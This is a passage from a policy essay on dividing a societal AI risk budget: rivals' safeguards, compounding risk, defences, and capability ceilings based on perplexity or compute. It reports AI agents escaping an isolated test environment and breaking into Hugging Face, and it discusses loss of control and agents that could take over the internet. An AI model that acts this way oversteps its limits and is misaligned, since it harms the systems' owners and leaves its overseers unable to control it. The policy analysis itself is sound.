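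These conditions are most nearly met when the rival's model has open weights, since nobody can withdraw it and hosting companies make it easy to use. Williams and colleagues suggest that the computing power required could still make it hard to switch from a closed model to an open one. But AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with an open model costs $46, so price is probably no longer much of an obstacle. A closed developer's safeguards would then mainly stop people who never look beyond the chatbot they know. That group probably includes some would-be attackers, though nobody has counted them.

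Accident risks mostly add up across developers. If a model gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company exposes more people. Loss of control works similarly, because each system is a separate chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour. A rival's carelessness about losing control is therefore a poor reason for a developer to relax its own precautions, since they still remove risk that its model would add to the rival's.

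### What a developer can know about its rivals

To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, a company has to make three judgements: that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If each judgement independently had an 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time.

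The first is hard even for a company's own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. A company knows less about its rivals, whose published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare with its own. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders who see only a model's answers can miss them. Williams and colleagues point out that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

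Developers are likely to err towards relaxing their limits, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own precautions and underrate a competitor's. Open weights reduce the information problem, since a company can download the rival's model and test it directly. But the third judgement requires an estimate of the total risk, which no developer or regulator has.

### How small increases multiply

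Small increases in risk can compound into a large one, even when each developer judges its own increase accurately. Suppose ten developers relax their limits in turn, and each raises the total risk by 10% over what it was just before. Each might correctly call its own increase small, but together they multiply the total by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, so a risk of 1% a year becomes 2.6%. With 20 developers, the total would be about 6.7 times the original. A single developer could also double the total over eight releases by raising it about 9% each time.

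If ten successive increases must stay within 10% overall, each developer can add only about 1%. A shared limit on increases therefore raises the same problem as a shared limit on risk, since someone has to divide it among the developers.

A fixed baseline at least shows how increases accumulate. Ten successive 10% increases would appear as a 159% rise. OpenAI defines its threshold for help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. Microsoft's baseline is the open-weight models currently available, so it can rise whenever a developer publishes a better one. OpenAI has a moving baseline too, because the group that decides whether its safeguards are sufficient also considers the risk from other companies' deployments.

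Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice the water heating up. They also describe a faster version, a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer causes many others to loosen their limits at once.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless rival would slow such a race but might not stop it. Suppose ten developers each pose a 0.1% risk, and these risks add up to a total of 1%. One developer raises its risk to 0.5%, which brings the total to 1.4%. The other nine then relax to 0.4%, so each is still safer than the first. The total is now about 4%, and the nine followers have together added far more risk than the developer that started it. The first follower raises the total by 21% and the last by only 8%, although both add 0.3 percentage points, so a test based on percentage increases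 becomes easier to pass as more developers relax.

New entrants make developers more likely to loosen their limits. OpenAI expects frontier hacking capabilities to spread beyond a few leading American companies before long. Each company that acquires them could release a less protected model, which could trigger the clauses in other developers' policies that let them loosen their own limits.

### The case for relaxing

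Safeguards delay releases, use computing power and block some harmless requests, even when they prevent no harm. If an attacker can get the same help from an open model, a closed developer that refuses may only inconvenience its customers. The American order of June 2026 had this problem if Anthropic was right that several other models could find the same software flaws.

The stronger argument is Anthropic's warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

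The argument can be correct under some conditions. Suppose the danger depends mainly on who reaches a new capability first. A careful developer would run a 1% risk and a careless one 5%, and each is equally likely to get there first, so the expected risk is 3%. If the careful developer slows down and its chance of being first falls to 20%, the expected risk rises to 4.2%, so keeping pace is safer. But if the careful developer can keep pace only by letting its own risk rise to 3.4%, the expected risk is also 4.2%, and keeping pace is no safer than slowing down.

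The argument supports relaxing limits only while the developer remains much safer than its rivals. Any company can believe this about itself, and one that overrates its safeguards will believe it too easily. The argument also applies much less to a developer several months behind the leaders, since it was unlikely to arrive first anyway.

### The case for holding a limit that others ignore

One developer's restraint looks less important as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each pose a 0.1% risk, one that eliminated its own risk would reduce the total by a tenth. With a hundred such developers, it would reduce the total by only about a hundredth, from 9.5% to 9.4%.

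But it would prevent almost as much harm. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, removing that developer's risk prevents about 1,000 expected deaths a year in the first case and about 900 in the second. The developer's share of the total has shrunk because others have added risk, and its own models are as dangerous as before. The developer's restraint loses most of its value only if the risks overlap, or if others have already made a catastrophe almost certain.

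Other industries rarely accept a competitor's failures as an excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another had caused more deaths. European transport rules do use a comparison, but it works in the opposite direction, since a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The closest parallel Williams and colleagues find is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already handle may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

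Courts may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to mine owners whose workers were exposed to asbestos at several mines. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. A company that had recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues offer this as an analogy and did not attempt a full legal analysis.

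#### Norms and bargaining

A developer's limits can also influence other developers. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, thezvi asked in a critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic had presented itself as an example to the industry, and eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to its first one. If one company's promises encouraged others to make their own, withdrawing those promises could encourage others to withdraw theirs. It is too early to tell whether that has happened, and Anthropic's influence would be hard to separate from commercial pressure.

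A company can also use its own limits to bargain. If it has kept its risk low, it can offer to continue as long as others do the same, and can show from experience how burdensome the safeguards are. Once it relaxes those limits, it has to ask rivals for restraint that it doesn't practise, and regulators have one fewer working example to draw on when setting a standard for everyone.

However, a company can hold its limit for years and get nothing in return. Unilateral restraint is most likely to work when there are only a handful of developers, because each can see and respond to what the others do. With a hundred developers, few would notice that one had become more careful, and some would have no interest in a deal.

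#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI showed in August 2026 that a leading developer can restrain itself without waiting for its rivals. Its models had escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in trial-and-error training for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

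These precautions reduced a risk that adds to the total, since a break-out at OpenAI would be just as harmful even if another company might also have one. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to secure its systems after they had failed. The pause is weaker evidence that companies would accept such restrictions for years to make up for someone else's carelessness.

### Dropping a limit or replacing it

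A developer that drops a limit and puts nothing in its place may raise its risk, and it also makes that risk harder for outsiders to judge. If it replaces the limit with disclosure, others can at least see what it is doing. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards. It says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the total. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

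Disclosure is useful for a risk budget mainly because a regulator could add up the figures if every developer published comparable ones, though it doesn't make a model safer by itself. However, the developers most likely to use up the budget are also the least likely to publish their figures.

A limit can also be conditional. Anthropic commits to delaying its models that can automate AI research, if necessary, until it matches its competitors' safety. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition avoids unilateral sacrifice and gives rivals a reason to prove that they are careful, but it becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently had a 90% chance of providing the evidence, all of them would do so 66% of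 the time with four competitors and only 12% with twenty.

Anthropic makes a similar promise to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only while there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Rivals are often only months behind, so the promise may seldom apply for long. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company may also pause in other circumstances, but Anthropic describes this as a freedom it always had. Competitors and regulators cannot rely on that freedom as they could on a commitment.

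Replacing individual limits with a collective rule would remove the need to trust each developer's judgement about the others. But a developer that drops its own limit before such a rule exists loses that limit without gaining a collective one. Anthropic says the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise supports controlling the pace of development through joint action by companies, backed by government measures to change incentives and monitor compliance.

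## Can the total be held without dividing it among actors?

A society could also try to keep the total risk constant without limiting each actor's share or the number of actors. It could strengthen its defences so that fewer attacks succeed, whoever launches them, or cap capability so that nobody has a model above a certain level. Both would offer some protection against people who would ignore a personal allowance.

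### How fast defences would have to improve

The yearly risk from deliberate attacks depends on how many holders there are, how often each attempts an attack and how often those attempts succeed. If the number of holders doubles every six months and each stays equally likely to attempt an attack, the chance of success must halve every six months to keep the total risk constant. The table starts with 1,000 holders, each with a one in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and uses a constant total risk of 1% a year.

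| Time | Holders | Expected attempts per year | Highest chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| After 1 year | 4,000 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| After 3 years | 64,000 | 6.4 | 0.16% |
| After 5 years | 1,024,000 | 102 | 0.01% |

At this rate, a defence that stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed offsets about 20 months of growth, after which the society needs another just as good. If better models also doubled attackers' chance of success every year, the same defence would last only about 13 months.

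Together, three independent defences that each stop 90% of attacks let through one in 1,000, which offsets five years of growth. But if one attack in 100 gets past all three for the same reason, such as a stolen password, they offset only a little over three years.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling which systems people build and how they spread becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. It urges governments to work on adaptation as well, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. These measures can help society avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For an attack on a power grid, they might be criminal penalties, better-protected control systems and backup generators. Remedies matter for a risk budget because they can keep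 a successful attack from becoming a catastrophe. If emergency services could contain half of all successful attacks, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall by half.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure, so policy should aim for resilience instead. They also think the best place to stop misuse is often outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. Their case is strong for harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as fraud, but weaker for an attack that needs to succeed only once, because the first failure might be catastrophic.

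### The defenders' head start

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She argued that stopping the spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell, and that societies should use that time to prepare.

The leading companies can help, because the performance effect tends to keep their models ahead. Heim and Pilz suggest in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that leaders could use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers' models can exploit them. Leaders can also afford to run many more copies of a model than most attackers can. Heim and Pilz want these companies to warn governments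 about new dangers as soon as they find them, because a government that learns of a capability only when it becomes public has lost the time it could have used to prepare.

The head start in hacking is short. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That four-month lag matches the lower end of the British institute's estimate. OpenAI calls this head start a "defenders window", a phrase from its president, Greg Brockman, and expects open models to keep approaching today's frontier.

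Z.ai lengthened the window a little by delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, above the scores of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but both American models did better on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

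The leaders will not always discover a danger first. Heim and Pilz note that a specialised model for predicting how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help someone develop a biological weapon, yet might need little computing power to train. If a small laboratory built and published such a model, defenders would have no head start, and nobody would have had a reason to watch that laboratory closely.

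### Defending software

Defenders have advantages in software. A company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer at almost no cost, and defenders can use a stronger model to search for flaws before attackers have one as good.

Finding only some of a system's flaws can still help defenders, though a single missed flaw is sometimes enough for an attacker. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws that attackers' models will be able to find in six months. If defenders find and fix 95% of them first, 50 remain, and an attacker who needs only one can still succeed. But if an attack requires three particular flaws, and each independently has a 5% chance of remaining, only one such attack in 8,000 would still be possible. Systems that force an attacker through several barriers therefore gain far more from a head start than systems with only one.

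#### When the fix reveals the flaw

Epoch AI's Firefox study from October 2026 showed a weakness in this kind of defence. GLM-5.3 turned fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks that each needed only one click from the victim.

The published fix gives an attacker a large advantage, because the changed code shows roughly where the flaw was. The study shows less about whether an open model can find unknown flaws unaided. It also covers only one browser, and other software may be easier or harder to attack. But the result matters for how quickly companies need to deliver fixes. If a company publishes a fix two weeks before users receive the update, the update arrives in time when attackers need a month to exploit the flaw, but users are exposed for 12 days when attackers need only two.

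At roughly $1,000 per attack, a criminal group could try to exploit 50 fixes a year for $50,000, and it would need only one attempt to succeed before the update arrived. Defenders could spend the same money to learn which fixes are easiest to exploit and ship those first. They could also hold back the code until the update is ready, but that is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers work in public.

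Even a fast update protects only the machines that install it. If 5% of a million computers never do, an attacker still has 50,000 targets. This has a limited effect on a risk budget, because a hacking catastrophe would usually require enormous damage, and an attack that reaches only 5% of its targets may fall well short. The exceptions are systems whose failure affects everyone else, such as power grids. Operators often run this equipment for decades and cannot easily restart it to install an update, so a six-month head start may be too short to protect it.

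### Defending against biological attacks

Heim and Pilz warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so greatly that even much better models would not be enough for defence. An AI model could help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it to billions. The first Covid-19 vaccines to pass full trials were approved almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record. An open model could match the frontier in less time than that. Defenders cannot use their head start to prepare a vaccine unless they can guess which pathogen an attacker will choose.

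More general defences don't have this problem. If each infected person passes a disease to three others on average, an outbreak grows quickly. Measures that cut transmission by 70%, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, would bring the average down to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. The same measures would work against many airborne diseases, whether natural or engineered, and a society could install them before it knew of any threat. But cutting transmission by that much would mean changing a large share of the world's buildings, and a more contagious disease would require a larger cut.

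| | Hacking | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Specific defence | Fix the flaw | Develop a vaccine or treatment |
| Time needed | Often days or weeks | Usually many months |
| Can defenders prepare it during a head start? | Yes, by searching for flaws | Only if they guess the pathogen |
| Cost of protecting one more target | Almost nothing, if it can update | Doses, staff and transport |
| General defence | Several barriers in each system | Cleaner air, masks, early detection |

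Heim and Pilz therefore make an exception for capabilities that are inherently hard to defend against and for systems that no one can control. They advise governments to watch for these early and prepare measures that could substantially delay their spread, including tighter control over computing power. The exception is large because it covers biological attacks, which are one of the most likely ways for a few people to cause a catastrophe.

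### A limit on how capable models become

If defences cannot keep up, a society could try to stop anyone from building models above a certain level. This ceiling would limit how much a model could help anyone, including people who want to cause harm. The number of people with a model at the ceiling would still grow, so the ceiling has to be low enough to keep total risk within the budget even after the model has spread everywhere. If 100 million people eventually had the model and one in ten million attempted an attack each year, there would be about ten attempts a year. To keep the annual risk to 1%, each attempt could have no more than a one in 1,000 chance of success.

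Nobody has proposed a ceiling derived this way. The leading companies' proposals from autumn 2026 would limit how fast capabilities grow, or set a temporary stopping point until safety methods improve.

#### Amodei's proposal for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

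His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

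In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Instead, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally.

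#### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed something closer to a ceiling. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

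For the measure itself, they turned to an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to compare models by how well they predict text. During its first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to give a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability that it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then over a text of n tokens

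log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one would score zero, and a model that always gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when they reach about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

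Models could pass such a limit quickly. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the older rate and less than seven weeks at the newer one.

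### Would a limit on perplexity work?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems.

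That stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

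In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would keep improving under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a line to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability from its perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If a dangerous ability were 14 points away, it would arrive in about two years under the limit instead of about one. Ivanov says the result may not apply to closed models, especially if developers could improve them only without lowering perplexity.

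Companies also split text into tokens differently, which affects the score. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have lower perplexity per token. If two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12, one that splits it into 15 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token and one that splits it into 20 has a loss of 0.6. Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

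Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to some words that occur in the text, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and would need access to the training methods and data. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

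Perplexity is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Moonshot changed its model's hacking score by removing security material, a step not aimed at the model's general ability, and a small model specialised in viruses could be dangerous while predicting ordinary text badly. Limiting biological risk would therefore require a separate ceiling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its computing power. These bear more directly on loss of control than on misuse.

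### Why a limit on computing power has to keep falling

Governments could limit training compute instead, which is easier to check from outside. The United States and China could, for instance, agree on a maximum size for training runs and track the chips needed for larger ones. But as algorithms improve, a run of the same size produces a more capable model. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three to hold capability constant.

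Smaller runs are much harder to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 might achieve, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Three years later, an equivalent run would take about 130 chips, which fit in 17 standard servers. Inspectors would easily find a building with 29,000 chips, but many universities and companies could have 130.

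The figure of 10^26 FLOPs is already out of date as a guide to the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25, a tenfold cut that would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, though another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models may well have used more than 10^26.

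The main argument for measuring perplexity, despite its faults, is that a perplexity limit would not need to fall each year to account for better pretraining algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. The limit might still have to tighten to offset better reinforcement learning.

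### Who would have to comply

A ceiling holds only if every developer that could exceed it stays within it. If one of them published the weights of a more capable model, attackers could use that model even if all the others held back.

The temptation to break the limit also grows with time. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, then after two years the first company to break the limit could train a model as if it had 36 times as much computing power. Someone could also leak or steal the unused algorithms, which would help developers outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too, although ideas would be harder for a government to monitor than chips.

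Who should set the limit is also in question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. If the leading companies set a limit at their own level, it could protect their position. An independent body could reduce that problem, but companies outside its jurisdiction might ignore it. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared limit.

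### Ceilings can cost defenders their lead

A ceiling can also weaken the other approach. If the leading developers stop at some level while open models are six months behind, the open models may reach that level about six months later. Defenders would then have no better models than attackers. That is acceptable if the ceiling is below the level at which models become dangerous. If the ceiling is higher, society has given up its head start and must rely on the defences it has already built.

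The effect of a slower pace depends on who slows down. Epoch AI estimates that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones in early 2026. If every developer then slowed to half speed, the same gap in capability would give defenders about eight months. If only the leaders slowed to half speed and the others kept their pace, the others would catch up in about eight months.

Defence and pacing could work together if the state of the defences determined the pace. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slower when they are not. He also warns that no one yet knows how to do this. For hacking, a regulator might require software companies to show that they can fix flaws faster than the newest models can exploit them. For biology, the regulator would probably have to limit the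 pace for much longer, because installing cleaner air systems or expanding vaccine production takes years.
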